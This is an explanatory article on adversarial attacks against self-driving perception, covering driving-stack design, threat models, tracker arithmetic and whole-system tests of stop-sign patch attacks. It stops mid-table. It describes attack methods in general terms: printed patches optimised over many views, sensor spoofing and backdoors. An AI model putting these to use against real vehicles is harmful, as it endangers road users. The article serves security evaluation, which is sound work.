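# Testing adversarial attacks on self-driving systems: why whole-system evaluation is needed and what shared platforms require

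## How does a self-driving system work, and what is an adversarial attack on it?

A self-driving system uses sensors, computers and software to steer, accelerate and brake a car with little or no help from a person. Much of the software consists of machine-learning models, which engineers train on examples because nobody can write rules for recognising every pedestrian or road sign. Altering an image in the right way, sometimes too slightly for a person to notice, can make a trained model misread it. An adversarial attack on a self-driving system exploits this weakness by changing what the car's sensors pick up, for example with a printed pattern stuck on a road sign, so that one of the models makes an error.

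Several more programs run between a model and the brakes, so an error in that model does not by itself determine what the car does. The driving stack is the full chain of software that turns sensor data into steering, throttle and braking.

### One stop sign, from the camera to the brakes

In a modular self-driving stack, separate programs each do one job and pass their results along. Autoware's *Architecture 1.0* describes the default stack of an open-source driving project, which has seven parts: sensing, map, localization (working out where the car is), perception, planning, control and the interface to the vehicle.

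The camera produces a frame, a grid of pixel values. Within perception, a neural network called a detector takes the frame and returns a list of objects, each with a label, a position and a confidence score, such as "stop sign, 40 metres ahead, 0.9". *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two common designs: one-stage detectors such as YOLO, which are usually faster, and two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN, which are usually more accurate.

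In Autoware, the detector processes each frame separately. A tracker then links the detections, so that a sign 40 metres ahead and a sign 39 metres ahead a moment later count as the same sign. The tracker also keeps a record of an object through frames in which the detector misses it. A common tracking method, the Kalman filter, forecasts where the object should be in the next frame and corrects the forecast with the next detection. Prediction software estimates where moving objects, such as the truck coming along the cross street, will be over the next few seconds.

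Planning turns all this into a path with a speed at every point. Autoware's *Stop Line* describes how the planning module handles a stop line. The module finds where the path crosses the line, then measures back along the path by the distance from the car's reference point to its front end, plus a margin. It places a stop point there and sets the planned speed beyond it to zero. Once the car has stood still for a set time, the module removes the stop point. Control software converts the plan into throttle, brake and steering commands, typically by comparing planned and actual speed and correcting the difference many times a second.

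The car slows, and the camera takes its next frame from slightly closer to the sign. At 30 miles per hour a car travels about 13.4 metres each second, so if its camera records 20 frames a second, the car moves roughly 0.7 metres closer to the sign between frames, and less as it brakes. Each new frame therefore depends partly on how the stack responded to the earlier ones.

In this procedure, Autoware takes the stop line from the map, which matters to anyone attacking stop signs. Autoware's *Stop line*, a guide for map makers, calls for them to draw a line beside any stop sign that has no painted line on the road, and to link the two in the map data. The planner works from that entry, so a sticker on the physical sign should not cancel the stop. Tesla relies much more on cameras. *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, a chapter of the Tesla Model S owner's manual, describes a feature that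 combines forward-facing cameras with GPS and map data, and warns that even the latest maps omit some stop signs. A sticker that is harmless to one car may therefore affect another, because the two get their stop sign information from different sources.

### Who is driving

The Tesla feature also leaves a person in charge. It slows the car to a stop at the stop line, and the driver presses the accelerator to continue. According to the manual, the driver is always responsible for deciding whether to stop or continue.

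Engineers grade driving automation on a scale from the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE), which runs from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) summarise the levels in *SoK*, a survey of research on attacks against driving software. At Level 1, the system handles either steering or speed. At Level 2, it handles both, but the driver must watch the road constantly. At Level 3, the driver may look away under set conditions but must take over when the system prompts them. A Level 4 system needs no driver within a limited range of roads and conditions, and a Level 5 system has no such limits.

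If an adversarial patch keeps a Level 2 car from detecting a stop sign, an attentive driver can still brake. In a Level 4 taxi, no one is expected to step in. A test of a driver-assistance feature therefore measures what the feature does when the driver does nothing, which only partly determines the risk of a crash.

### When one network does the driving

An end-to-end driving model replaces most of the modular chain with one neural network that maps sensor data to a planned path or to control commands. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea from networks that turned a camera image directly into a steering command to current models, most of which output a path for a separate controller to follow.

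The label has become loose. Guan and colleagues apply it wherever training optimises the whole mapping from inputs to driving, even if recognisable steps survive inside. UniAD, a model from 2023, still has parts for detection, tracking and prediction, but its designers organised them around the final plan. Autoware's *Autonomous driving stack architecture*, the project's roadmap, separates two stages that the label tends to blur. In one, a learned perception module passes an explicit description of the scene to a learned planner, and engineers can inspect what passes between them. In the other, a single network holds everything implicitly, with no separate detection of lanes or traffic lights. (Some networks of this type, vision-language-action models, build on a language model and can also write out their reasoning.)

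In a single network of that sort, the sign's pixels affect the planned path through a great many internal numbers, without a separate list containing an entry such as "stop sign, 40 metres ahead". If the car fails to stop, engineers therefore cannot simply look up whether the network detected the sign. The fault may even lie in the training examples. According to the Autoware roadmap, a network trained to imitate people may reproduce the behaviour of drivers who ignore stop signs.

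Shen and colleagues wrote in 2022 that industry-grade systems were mostly modular and that end-to-end designs were used only for demonstration. That description is now dated, as Autoware's code collection includes software to run VAD, a single network that turns six camera images into a path. However, Autoware version 2.0.0 launches the rule-based stack by default.

### What an attacker can do

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks on predictive models partly by when they happen. In a poisoning attack, the adversary interferes with training, for instance by adding altered examples to the data. In an evasion attack, the adversary alters the input to a trained model, such as by putting a patch on a stop sign.

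Let *x* be the camera image, *f* the detector and *δ* the attacker's change. The attacker looks for a *δ* that makes *f*(*x* + *δ*) wrong while keeping *δ* within some limit. Purely digital experiments often let each pixel change by only a small amount. An attacker on the road can't control every pixel that a passing car's camera will record, so road attacks usually limit the area of the change instead. They use an adversarial patch, a pattern that can have any colours but must stay inside a region such as the face of the sign.

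A patch also has to work from many positions, because one sticker appears in hundreds of frames at different sizes and angles. Attack designers handle this with a technique called Expectation over Transformation, which optimises the patch over simulated views. For each view *t*, they compute a loss *L*, a number that grows as the detector's output gets further from the truth. They then search for the *δ* that maximises the average of *L*(*f*(*t*(*x* + *δ*))) across all views. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, give the example of ShapeShifter, an attack that used this technique to design altered stop signs.

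A hiding attack stops the system from detecting a real object, and an appearing attack makes it detect an object that is not there. In research on traffic signs, the most practical tools are stickers on the real sign for hiding attacks and whole-sign posters for appearing attacks, according to *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024).

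Besides using printed material, attackers can change an object's shape, often with a 3D printer, or shine light on it. Gupta and Passerone describe researchers who used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a speed-limit sign, and others who designed patches that take effect only when a car's headlights shine on them at night. Interfering with the sensors themselves takes more equipment. Shen and colleagues list lasers that add false points to the readings of a LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance with light pulses), fake radar and GPS signals, sound that disturbs a camera's stabiliser, and translucent film stuck to the lens.

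Tampering with software requires access to the car's computers or to the environment where engineers develop the system. Attackers can install malware, alter messages between modules, or plant backdoors, which are hidden responses trained into a model and later set off by a chosen trigger. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) also covers network attacks that hijack control commands or disrupt their timing. An intruder with that much access may not need to fool a model. In Shen and colleagues' survey, about 63 percent of the attacks changed the physical scene, 28 percent interfered with sensors and 11 percent went through software, with a few counted in more than one category.

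### What the attacker knows

A claim that an attack works means little without a threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, can reach and knows. Gupta and Passerone divide access into physical (objects near the road, exposed sensors), remote (signals and transmitted data) and privileged (stored data, software, model settings), and they judge each attack by the access it needs. Attacking with a printed patch takes little skill but needs a clear line of sight to the camera. Spoofing a radar requires radio equipment and more expertise.

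Attacks are classified by how much the attacker knows about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture and training data. NIST calls full knowledge a very strong assumption and justifies it as a way to test against the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the inside of the system, and a gray-box attacker has partial knowledge.

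Definitions of black-box and gray-box attacks vary. NIST allows a black-box attacker to submit inputs to the model and see its outputs, including confidence scores, while Shen and colleagues classify attacks that need those scores as gray-box. A reader comparing two "black-box" attacks therefore has to check which of them assume the attacker can query the model.

Carmakers do not publish their models, so attacks on commercial cars usually rely on transfer. The attacker builds the pattern against a surrogate, a similar model that anyone can download, then tries it on the target, hoping it causes the same mistake in both. Wang, Xie and colleagues treat this as the most realistic threat model for cars on sale.

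"Adversarial" has a second meaning in self-driving car testing. Engineers who simulate difficult traffic may call a driver who cuts in sharply, or a pedestrian who steps out without warning, an adversarial road user. At the stop sign, this could be a truck that crosses from the side without stopping. The car's models may interpret the scene perfectly, and the hard part is responding to it. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar distinction by treating failures in bad weather as a matter for functional testing, separate from attacks. Below, "adversarial" refers only to inputs that someone built to fool a model.

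### Two levels of test

Component-level evaluation tests an attack on one model, without the rest of the driving system or a moving car. To test a patch stuck on a stop sign, for example, the tester films the sign from a range of distances, feeds the frames to the detector, and counts the frames in which the detector finds no sign. If it misses the sign in 60 of 100 frames, the attack success rate is 60 percent.

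System-level evaluation runs the whole stack and scores the attack by how the vehicle drives. The tester repeatedly sends the car towards the sign and counts the runs in which it crosses the stop line. Wang, Luo and colleagues define the violation rate as the number of those runs divided by the total, so three crossings in ten runs give 30 percent. A tester can't calculate this rate from the 60 percent, which is a share of frames rather than runs. Both figures need a baseline from the same test with a clean sign, because detectors miss distant signs and cars overrun stop lines even without an attack.

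A system-level test has to specify far more than a detector and a set of pictures. Wang, Luo and colleagues group the requirements under three headings:

- the driving stack, including tracking, planning and control;
- the vehicle's physical properties, such as how hard it can brake and where the camera sits, which helps determine the distance at which the stop line drops out of view;
- the scenario, meaning the road, the speed limit, the position of the sign and the rule that the attacker wants the car to break.

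Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues use "model-level" to mean roughly the same as "component-level", and say a system-level failure occurs when the vehicle doesn't meet its functional or safety requirements. By that definition, if a patch defeats the detector in some frames but the car still stops at the line, the patch hasn't caused a system-level failure.

### Open loop and closed loop

In an open-loop test, the software processes recorded data, and its outputs don't affect the data that comes next. Suppose the recording shows a human driver braking for a stop sign. If the software misses the sign and orders no braking, the next frame still shows the view from a car that is slowing down. *UniAda* (2026), an attack on end-to-end models, works in this setting. Researchers commonly score open-loop attacks by how much the model's output for the altered image differs from its output for the original.

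In a closed-loop test, the system's actions change what it senses next. If the system misses the sign, the car does not brake, so it reaches the sign sooner and has fewer frames in which to detect it. The system may also recover, since detecting the sign a few metres later can still trigger the brakes, and the test records whether the car stops in time. Guan and colleagues note that open-loop scoring cannot measure this kind of recovery. Testers can run closed-loop tests in a simulator or with a real vehicle, sometimes with the software controlling only the steering. *AD2* (2026), which tested attacks in the simulator CARLA, describes closed-loop evaluation as still rare in research on adversarial attacks.

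A test can run the whole stack without being closed-loop. For example, a tester could replay the recorded approach through the detector, tracker and planner and log every brake command, but the recorded car would stop regardless of those commands. Shen and colleagues count a test as system-level only if it covers both the full stack and closed-loop control, so this replay would not qualify. Some designs are intermediate, such as NAVSIM, a benchmark that Guan and colleagues discuss. It evaluates planned paths against real sensor recordings in a simulation where the surroundings do not react to the car, which gives up full interaction but allows real images and more tests.

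## Why can an attack fool a model and leave the car's driving unchanged?

Shen and colleagues describe two gaps that an attacker must cross to make a car run a stop sign. The first is between the physical world and the model, because the attacker can put a sticker on a sign but the detector works on pixels. The second is between the model and the car's behaviour, because the car may still stop even if the detector misses the sign.

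The gap between the world and the model exists because attack designers work backwards. They calculate which pixels would confuse a detector, and then need a physical object that produces those pixels through a real camera, from many distances and in changing light. Printers can't reproduce every colour, so designers often add a penalty for unprintable ones. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes early attempts that fell short, including altered images that fooled a detector throughout a digital sequence but failed in most of the physical one. By 2019 the gap had narrowed, and one team's stickers worked in 72 percent of frames while a car drove at a steady 30 km/h on a real road.

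Even when an attack fools the model, whether the car stops depends on its tracker, its braking distance, its other sources of information, and how its view changes as it moves.

### What the tracker does with a missed detection

A tracker creates a track, its record of one object, only after the detector has found that object in a set number of consecutive frames, which filters out brief false alarms. It deletes the track only after a set number of consecutive frames without a matching detection, so an occasional miss does no harm. Until the track is deleted, the planner keeps treating the object as present.

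Jia and colleagues take their main settings from an earlier paper, which bases both frame counts on the camera's frame rate. A track starts after 0.2 seconds of detections and ends after two seconds of missed detections, which is 6 frames and 60 frames at 30 frames a second.

If the car is already tracking a stop sign when a patch begins to work, the detector must miss the sign 60 times in a row before the car stops tracking it, because a single detection restarts the count. Even 59 misses out of 60, or 98.3 percent, isn't enough. Jia and colleagues conclude that an attack aimed only at the detector needs a success rate above 98 percent, which no published attack had reached at the time.

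That figure applies to one two-second window, not to the attack's average over the whole approach. An attack that hides the sign in every frame of that window and in no others could average 50 percent over a four-second approach and still delete the track. Even an attack that averages 98 percent could fail, because the few remaining detections may be timed so that they keep the track alive.

If an attack hides the sign in a share *p* of frames, each frame is independent of the others, and the tracker deletes an object after *R* misses in a row, the chance of deleting the track in a given window of *R* frames is *p*^*R*. With a 60-frame window, an attack that hides the sign in 98 percent of frames has about a 30 percent chance of success (0.98^60), while one that hides it in 90 percent of frames has about a 0.2 percent chance (0.90^60).

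A longer approach gives the attacker more opportunities to cause 60 misses in a row. Over 120 frames, the chance of at least one such run is about 65 percent for the attack that causes a miss in 98 percent of frames, but still only 1.3 percent for the attack that does so in 90 percent.

Much depends on the tracker's settings, though. Wang, Luo and colleagues collected three pairs of settings. Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving stack, creates a track after 4 detections and deletes it after 6 misses. Autoware.AI, an early version of Autoware, uses 3 and 5. The third pair, 4 and 40, is the research setting again, for a camera recording 20 frames a second. The table gives the chance that an attack clears one window under each pair, again assuming independent frames.

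| Straight misses that delete a track | Attack hides 70% of frames | Attack hides 90% of frames | Attack hides 98% of frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (Autoware.AI) | 17% | 59% | 90% |
| 6 (Apollo) | 12% | 53% | 89% |
| 40 (research setting, 20 frames a second) | under 0.001% | 1.5% | 45% |
| 60 (research setting, 30 frames a second) | under 0.001% | 0.2% | 30% |

An attack that fools the detector in 90 percent of frames has almost no chance of defeating a tracker with the research setting, but would succeed more than half the time with Apollo's. Jia and colleagues note that real deployments usually use smaller values than the research paper recommends. Their 98 percent requirement is therefore correct for the tracker they describe, but it is little evidence about a car whose tracker drops an undetected object after a third of a second.

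### Why the frames are not independent

If a printed patch works in one frame, it will probably work in the next, because consecutive frames show the same sign at nearly the same size and in the same light. The convenient assumption that each frame is an independent coin toss is therefore almost certainly wrong for a printed patch.

This kind of clustering helps the attacker. If an attack hides the sign in 90 percent of frames and a miss follows a miss 99 percent of the time, the chance of 60 misses in a row is 0.9 × 0.99^59, or about 50 percent. With the same frame score but independent frames, it is 0.2 percent. If the detector instead catches the sign in exactly every tenth frame, the attack still scores 90 percent, but the track never expires. A frame score of 90 percent alone is therefore compatible with anything from no chance to a 90 percent chance of hiding the sign for 60 frames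 in a row.

This also affects how to read simulations. Wang, Luo and colleagues filmed printed stop signs on a real road and measured how often each detector found the sign in each distance band, mostly five metres wide. They then used those rates to drop detections at random in a driving simulator. If the attack succeeded in 60 percent of the frames in a band, each detection in that band had a 60 percent chance of being dropped. This method captures how the attack's success changes with distance, but within a band it treats every frame as independent. If real misses come in clusters, the simulation will produce too few long runs of misses and make the attack look weaker than it is.

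Trackers tolerate missed detections because ordinary detectors make scattered mistakes. A patch that stays on the sign for the whole approach can keep the detector failing, which the tracker's rule for deleting tracks handles much less well.

### Which errors the tracker lets through

All of this assumes that the car was tracking the sign before the attack took effect. Attacking from the moment the sign comes into view is easier, because the attack only has to prevent four detections in a row. If it hides the sign in 90 percent of frames, independently, the chance of four consecutive detections anywhere in 100 frames is below 1 percent. If it hides the sign in only half the frames, the chance is about 97 percent. The same 90 percent attack can therefore be nearly certain to keep a track from forming, but nearly certain to fail at removing one that formed before the patch started to work.

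Appearing attacks are also easier than hiding attacks. Under the research setting, a fake object must be detected in six straight frames to enter the tracker's list. A pattern that produces the false detection in 90 percent of frames has a 53 percent chance of producing it in all six frames of a given run. The tracker then keeps the fake object for up to two seconds after the detector stops detecting it, under the same rule that makes a real sign hard to erase.

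The rule of 60 misses has exceptions. Jia and colleagues tested a hiding patch on 20 clips of recorded driving, and it sometimes broke the track with far fewer misses, in up to about 25 percent of cases. They attribute this to changes in the car's heading while the object was missing. When the detector found the object again, it was no longer where the Kalman filter had forecast, so the tracker failed to match the new detection to the forecast. They also designed an attack that exploits this matching step. These tests measured whether the tracker lost its match with the object, not how a car would drive, and a planner might have coped with that loss too.

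### How far away the error happens

A car travelling at speed *v* that brakes at a constant rate *a* takes *v*/*a* seconds to stop. Its average speed over that time is *v*/2, so it covers *v*²/(2*a*). Wang, Luo and colleagues use braking rates of 3.4 metres per second squared for a normal, safe stop and 6.0 for the hardest stop. The table gives the resulting stopping distances. It also gives the distance a car covers in two seconds at constant speed, because the research tracker keeps an unseen object for that long.

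| Speed | Hardest stop (6.0 m/s²) | Normal stop (3.4 m/s²) | Road covered in two seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 10 m | 18 m | 22 m |
| 30 mph | 15 m | 26 m | 27 m |
| 35 mph | 20 m | 36 m | 31 m |

These are minimum figures, because they leave out the time the software and brakes take to respond. Half a second of delay adds almost 7 metres at 30 mph.

Failing to detect a stop sign at 60 metres doesn't affect how a car drives at 30 mph, because the car doesn't have to act for another 30 metres or more. At 15 metres, it can only just stop at the line by braking as hard as possible. If it is closer than that and still at full speed, detecting the sign comes too late to prevent a violation. Wang, Luo and colleagues define the system-critical range as the stretch from the distance at which the detector can first pick out an unaltered sign, at least occasionally, down to the minimum braking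 distance. To make the car overrun the line, the attacker needs the sign to be absent from the tracker when the car reaches the minimum braking distance.

At 30 mph, to remove an existing track before the last possible braking point, a patch must make the detector miss the sign in every frame for two seconds, as the car closes from about 42 metres to 15. With Apollo's six-frame rule and a camera running at 20 frames a second, the patch needs only 0.3 seconds of misses, or 4 metres of road. The sign grows to nearly three times its original width in the image during the two-second attack, but by only about a quarter during the shorter one, a range of sizes that one printed pattern can cover far more easily.

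Higher speed makes an attack harder in one way and easier in another. A faster car needs more room to stop, so the attack has to work further from the sign. But the car also captures fewer frames per metre, so two seconds of missed detections covers more road. A component-level score averaged across all distances doesn't show either effect.

### What other sensors and maps add

Self-driving cars rarely depend on one source of information. Shen and colleagues built a test stack with an optional fusion step, in which the tracker accepts detections from the camera and from a map that records where the signs are. With that option on, the tracker still receives a stop sign from the map even if a patch prevents every camera detection of it. Autoware's reliance on mapped stop lines has a similar effect.

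How much protection this gives depends on what information the second source provides. Radar can confirm that a stopped truck is blocking the lane, but it can't detect the word on a sign. A map can show a permanent stop sign, but not a pedestrian or a sign that road workers put up this morning. The rule for combining sources matters just as much. If the stack brakes when either source reports an obstacle, a hiding attack has to fool both, while an appearing attack needs to fool only one. If the stack brakes only when both sources report an obstacle, a hiding attack needs to fool only one, while an appearing attack has to fool both.

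Adding a sensor does not rule out an attack. Shen and colleagues cite attacks that used specially shaped 3D objects to fool systems combining cameras with LiDAR. Combining sensors adds the most difficulty for an attacker when they fail for different reasons, but a solid object with a misleading shape can affect several at once.

### What changes as the car moves

In a closed loop, the car gets closer to anything it has failed to notice. An object's width in an image is inversely proportional to its distance, so a sign looks twice as wide at 20 metres as it did at 40. Most detectors recognise the larger sign more easily, and a patch designed for a distant sign may stop working.

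Suppose a car approaches a stop sign at 30 mph with a camera recording 20 frames a second, and a patch hides the sign completely until the car is 20 metres away, then stops working. The tracker needs four detections to register the sign, which takes about 0.2 seconds, and the car travels 2.7 metres in that time. Tracking therefore starts at about 17 metres, and the car brakes hard and stops a couple of metres short of the line. If the patch works until 17 metres instead, tracking starts at about 14 metres and the car slightly overruns the line. Testing the detector alone, on a 45-metre approach filmed at constant speed, would give similar attack success rates of 56 percent of frames in the first case and 62 percent in the second, although the car breaks the rule only in the second.

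Feedback can also help the attack. The planner in Shen and colleagues' test stack starts a normal stop once a tracked stop sign comes within braking distance, but it speeds up again if the track disappears. At 30 mph, braking begins 26 metres from the stop line. If the detector misses the sign from that moment on, a tracker that keeps undetected objects for 40 frames drops it two seconds later. By then the car has slowed to about 15 mph and is 6 metres from the line, and the planner accelerates.

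Some of those misses happen closer than 15 metres, where detections are supposed to make almost no difference. But the 15-metre figure assumes the car is still travelling at 30 mph. Once the car has begun to slow, its minimum braking distance shrinks, and the attack can still interrupt a stop that would have succeeded. A planner that commits to stopping once it has started would remove this weakness. The near edge of the system-critical range therefore depends partly on the planner, and a test that fixes it in advance from the car's initial speed may leave out some successful attacks.

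### Where the argument comes from

Safety engineers worked out most of this reasoning before security researchers applied it to patches. In *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) studied when an image classifier's error would make an automatic emergency braking system fail. Their simulated car approached a stationary vehicle. Radar measured the distance out to 30 metres, and beyond that the car relied on a camera and a classifier to warn of an obstacle. The safety rule required the distance to stay above zero.

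Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia simulated the car at starting speeds of up to 40 mph and starting distances of up to 60 metres, first with a perfect classifier and then with one that was always wrong. In some cases, the car started too fast and too close to avoid a crash even with the perfect classifier. In others, it was safe even when the classifier was always wrong, because radar took over in time. If *U*⁺ is the set of starting conditions that are safe with the perfect classifier, and *U*⁻ is the set that are safe with the one that is always wrong, the classifier's answer matters only in *U*⁺ minus *U*⁻, which they call the region of uncertainty.

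They then searched that region for pictures that a real classifier, AlexNet, got wrong. One misclassified picture led to a crash when the car started at 25 mph from 40 metres away. At the same speed from 45 metres, another candidate error was harmless. A second classifier, Inception-v3, failed to recognise a car less than 5 metres ahead, but the system was using radar at that range, so the error did not affect the car's driving.

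In the study's second simulation, a car had to brake for cows and had no radar to fall back on. Most of the misclassified pictures the team tried led to a collision, so the study does not suggest that errors are usually harmless. Neither simulation involved an attacker; the pictures varied in ordinary ways, such as brightness and the position of the obstacle. Accidental errors may fall outside the region of uncertainty most of the time, but an attacker who knows where that region lies can target it.

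Dreossi, Jha and Seshia (2018) applied the idea to adversarial attacks in *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*. They argued that research had mostly ignored the system around the model, and that the search for adversarial examples should concentrate on those that change the whole system's behavior. *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) gives the definition behind this approach. The attacker starts from a description of a scene, such as where the objects are, and a renderer turns it into the model's input. That input counts as adversarial only if it makes the closed-loop system violate its specification.

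Security research on self-driving cars was slow to test whole systems. Shen and colleagues found system-level evaluation in about a quarter of the work they surveyed, and in only 7 percent of the work on attacks against camera object detection. Comparable surveys found it in all the attack research on drones and in 94 percent of the attack research on speech and speaker recognition. Part of the reason is that a self-driving test vehicle costs about $250,000, by Shen and colleagues' estimate, and adapting a simulator for attacks takes considerable engineering work.

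According to Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues, two safety standards now link errors in a model to failures of the system and stress the need to know which inputs matter for safety. The standards are ANSI/UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, and ISO/PAS 8800, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The researchers also cite earlier work by Salay and colleagues, who found that safety requirements for the whole system were not linked to performance guarantees for its perception software.

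ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), has a clause on how a root cause leads to an error and its consequences, part of which classifies errors by their effect on safety. ISO describes the document's scope as addressing undesired behaviour "at the vehicle level" when AI elements produce inadequate or faulty outputs. The document builds on two older standards, ISO 26262, which deals with malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers functions that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation. Engineers working on the whole vehicle analyse hazards under those two standards, and ISO/PAS 8800 provides a method for deriving safety requirements for the AI system. ISO has listed the 2024 edition for revision since February 2026.

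## What happened when stop-sign attacks were tested in a complete driving system?

Stop signs were the most common target in research on fooling driving systems, but when Shen and colleagues surveyed the field in 2022, they found no stop-sign attack tested in a complete driving stack. Their survey covered 53 papers, which they counted as 63 entries because some papers dealt with several components. Only 16 of the 63 entries (25.4 percent) included a system-level test, and the rest tested the component alone.

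Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues later searched for papers published between January 2017 and January 2024. Their search terms matched almost any paper about attacks and autonomous vehicles, and returned 9,748 results. The team read 50 papers in full and kept 21 (18 on cars and three on drones). Some of the 29 they dropped had tested attacks only on recorded data or filmed from a car with a human driver. Others had run an attack on a vehicle but reported no system-level failure. The 21 remaining papers therefore show what attacks can do to a vehicle, but not how often attacks fail.

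### Three attacks in a simulator

Shen and colleagues ran the missing whole-system test on a prototype of a shared evaluation platform called PASS. They chose three attacks that hide a stop sign, each aimed at a different detector: ShapeShifter against Faster R-CNN, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2) against YOLOv2, and Seeing Isn't Believing (SIB) against YOLOv3. The simulated car drove along a straight city street towards a stop sign at an intersection. The team used 45 combinations of five speeds from 10 to 30 mph, three lighting conditions and three kinds of weather.

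The stack processed 20 frames a second. Its tracker used the research setting (4 detections to create a track, 40 misses to delete it), and its planner braked at the normal rate.

The team used the code that ShapeShifter's designers had published. They rebuilt RP2 from its description, and their version hid the sign in 66.4 percent of frames, close to the 63.5 percent its designers reported. They could not get SIB to work as well as its designers had, so they made the simulator drop detections at the rates in the original SIB paper, which ranged from 32 to 94 percent at distances of 5 to 25 metres. Changing the light or weather therefore made no difference to the SIB runs.

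RP2 and SIB never made the car cross the stop line. ShapeShifter did, but only at 10 mph. The table gives ShapeShifter's results from ten runs at each speed, at noon in clear weather, for a version of the stack that detected signs by camera alone.

| Speed | Frames missed within 10 m | Frames missed within 20 m | Frames missed within 30 m | Runs that crossed the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 91.3% | 78.8% | 67.4% | 100% |
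| 15 mph | 99.8% | 82.2% | 60.4% | 0% |
| 20 mph | 100% | 87.8% | 68.6% | 0% |
| 25 mph | 100% | 88.0% | 69.2% | 0% |
| 30 mph | 100% | 88.7% | 71.2% | 0% |

Within both 10 and 20 metres of the sign, the attack had its lowest frame score at the only speed where it worked. This is probably partly because a braking car spends longer close to the sign, where this patch is most effective, and so collects extra frames in which the detector misses the sign. In a closed-loop test, the frame score depends partly on how the car drives, so the attack can look better when the car stops successfully.

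Speed mattered because the tracker deletes a sign's track only after two full seconds without a detection, so the patch must hide the sign for that long before the car starts a normal stop. At 10 mph, that means from about 12 metres away to 3 metres, which is mostly within the range where ShapeShifter worked best. At 15 mph the stretch runs from 20 metres to 7, and at 30 mph from 53 metres to 26. ShapeShifter was weaker at longer distances. The 10 mph figures imply that it hid the sign in only about two-thirds of frames between 10 and 20 metres, and each detection in that stretch restarted the tracker's count.

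Shen and colleagues also calculated a score meant to capture sustained success, the highest share of misses in any 50 consecutive frames. High scores did not reliably lead to violations, even though the tracker deletes a sign after 40 misses. ShapeShifter scored at least 97 percent at every speed but failed to cause violations above 10 mph. RP2 scored 100 percent at 10 mph but failed to cause violations at any speed. The score doesn't account for when the 50 frames occur. A long run of misses doesn't cause a violation if it ends while the car still has room to detect the sign and brake, or if it begins after the car has stopped.

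In another version of the stack, the tracker also accepted stop signs from a map. ShapeShifter then failed at 10 mph too.

These results depend heavily on the tracker's two-second memory. With Apollo's rule of 6 misses, ShapeShifter would probably have succeeded at 15 mph, because it would have needed to hide the sign only between about 9 and 7 metres, well inside the range where it scored 99.8 percent. The 45 combinations also provide less evidence about light and weather than their number suggests, because the detailed results vary those conditions only at 25 mph. The same patch can succeed or fail depending on the car's speed and how long its tracker retains a sign it no longer detects, and this finding transfers best to other cars.

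### Printed signs on a real road

The 2022 test used camera images from a simulator. In 2023, Wang, Luo and colleagues replaced these with measurements from a real road. They filmed printed signs, then dropped detections in simulation at the measured rates. *On the System-Level Effectiveness of Physical Object-Hiding Adversarial Attack in Autonomous Driving* (2022), their earlier short conference paper, reported early results for two attacks and found no effect on the car at speeds common on roads with stop signs.

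The full study covered four detectors: YOLOv2, YOLOv3, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. Wang and colleagues picked the most effective published attack on each, which gave them RP2, SIB and a newer attack, Fooling the Eyes (FTE). They also tested FTE on YOLOv3, making five attack-detector pairs. They printed each sign at full size across several sheets of paper and filmed it with a phone at distances from 45 metres down to 4 metres, divided into nine bands. Each detection rate comes from at least 400 frames.

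The camera's path greatly affected how often the attack hid the sign. Earlier studies had moved the camera straight towards the sign and turned the sign to imitate different angles. Wang and colleagues filmed along the line a car would take, with the sign at the side of the road. When they repeated the original RP2 set-up, covering the last 30 feet (9 metres), their copy of the attack hid the sign in 61.0 percent of frames. From the driving lane, it hid the sign in 10 percent of frames between 5 and 10 metres, and in 42 percent between 4 and 5 metres. The distance ranges don't match exactly, but much of RP2's published success seems to have depended on pointing the camera at the sign.

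The simulated stack combined a Kalman filter tracker with a planner from Apollo and a speed controller from OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. The car approached the sign ten times each at 25, 30 and 35 mph, the usual speeds for roads with stop signs, from varying starting positions. The attacks hid the sign from the detector in about 45 percent of frames, averaged over the five pairs, but Wang and colleagues report that none of the attacks caused a violation.

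In the tests, the tracker always had the sign on its list before the car reached its minimum braking distance. For example, when SIB was used against YOLOv3 at 30 mph, the car needed about 15 metres to stop under its hardest braking. Between 20 and 15 metres from the sign, the detector still found the attacked sign in 90.4 percent of frames. The car records seven or eight frames over that stretch, so it had roughly a nine in ten chance of getting the four consecutive detections needed to start a track. The tracker's long memory hardly mattered in this case, because the patch stopped working early enough for a new track to form in time.

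### How much of the 71 percent came from the patch?

RP2 against YOLOv2 had the highest success rate among the original attacks, at 71.2 percent of frames. Because the violation rate was zero, this looks like strong evidence that a driving stack can tolerate a very high error rate. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, for instance, cites the result as misdetection above 70 percent with no effect on the system, and gives it as a central motivation for closed-loop tests on hardware.

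However, YOLOv2 also misses most clean signs over the same distances. The 71.2 percent is a plain average over the nine distance bands, and we can calculate the same average without the attack from Wang and colleagues' detection rates for the clean sign. YOLOv2 missed the clean sign in 0 percent of frames in the two bands closer than 10 metres, 28.7 percent between 10 and 15 metres, 68.7 percent between 15 and 20 metres, and 100 percent in all five bands beyond that. The average is (0 + 0 + 28.7 + 68.7 + 500) / 9, or 66.4 percent, so the patch added about 5 percentage points.

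Here is the same comparison for all five pairs:

| Attack and detector | Frames missed, attacked sign | Frames missed, clean sign | Added by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
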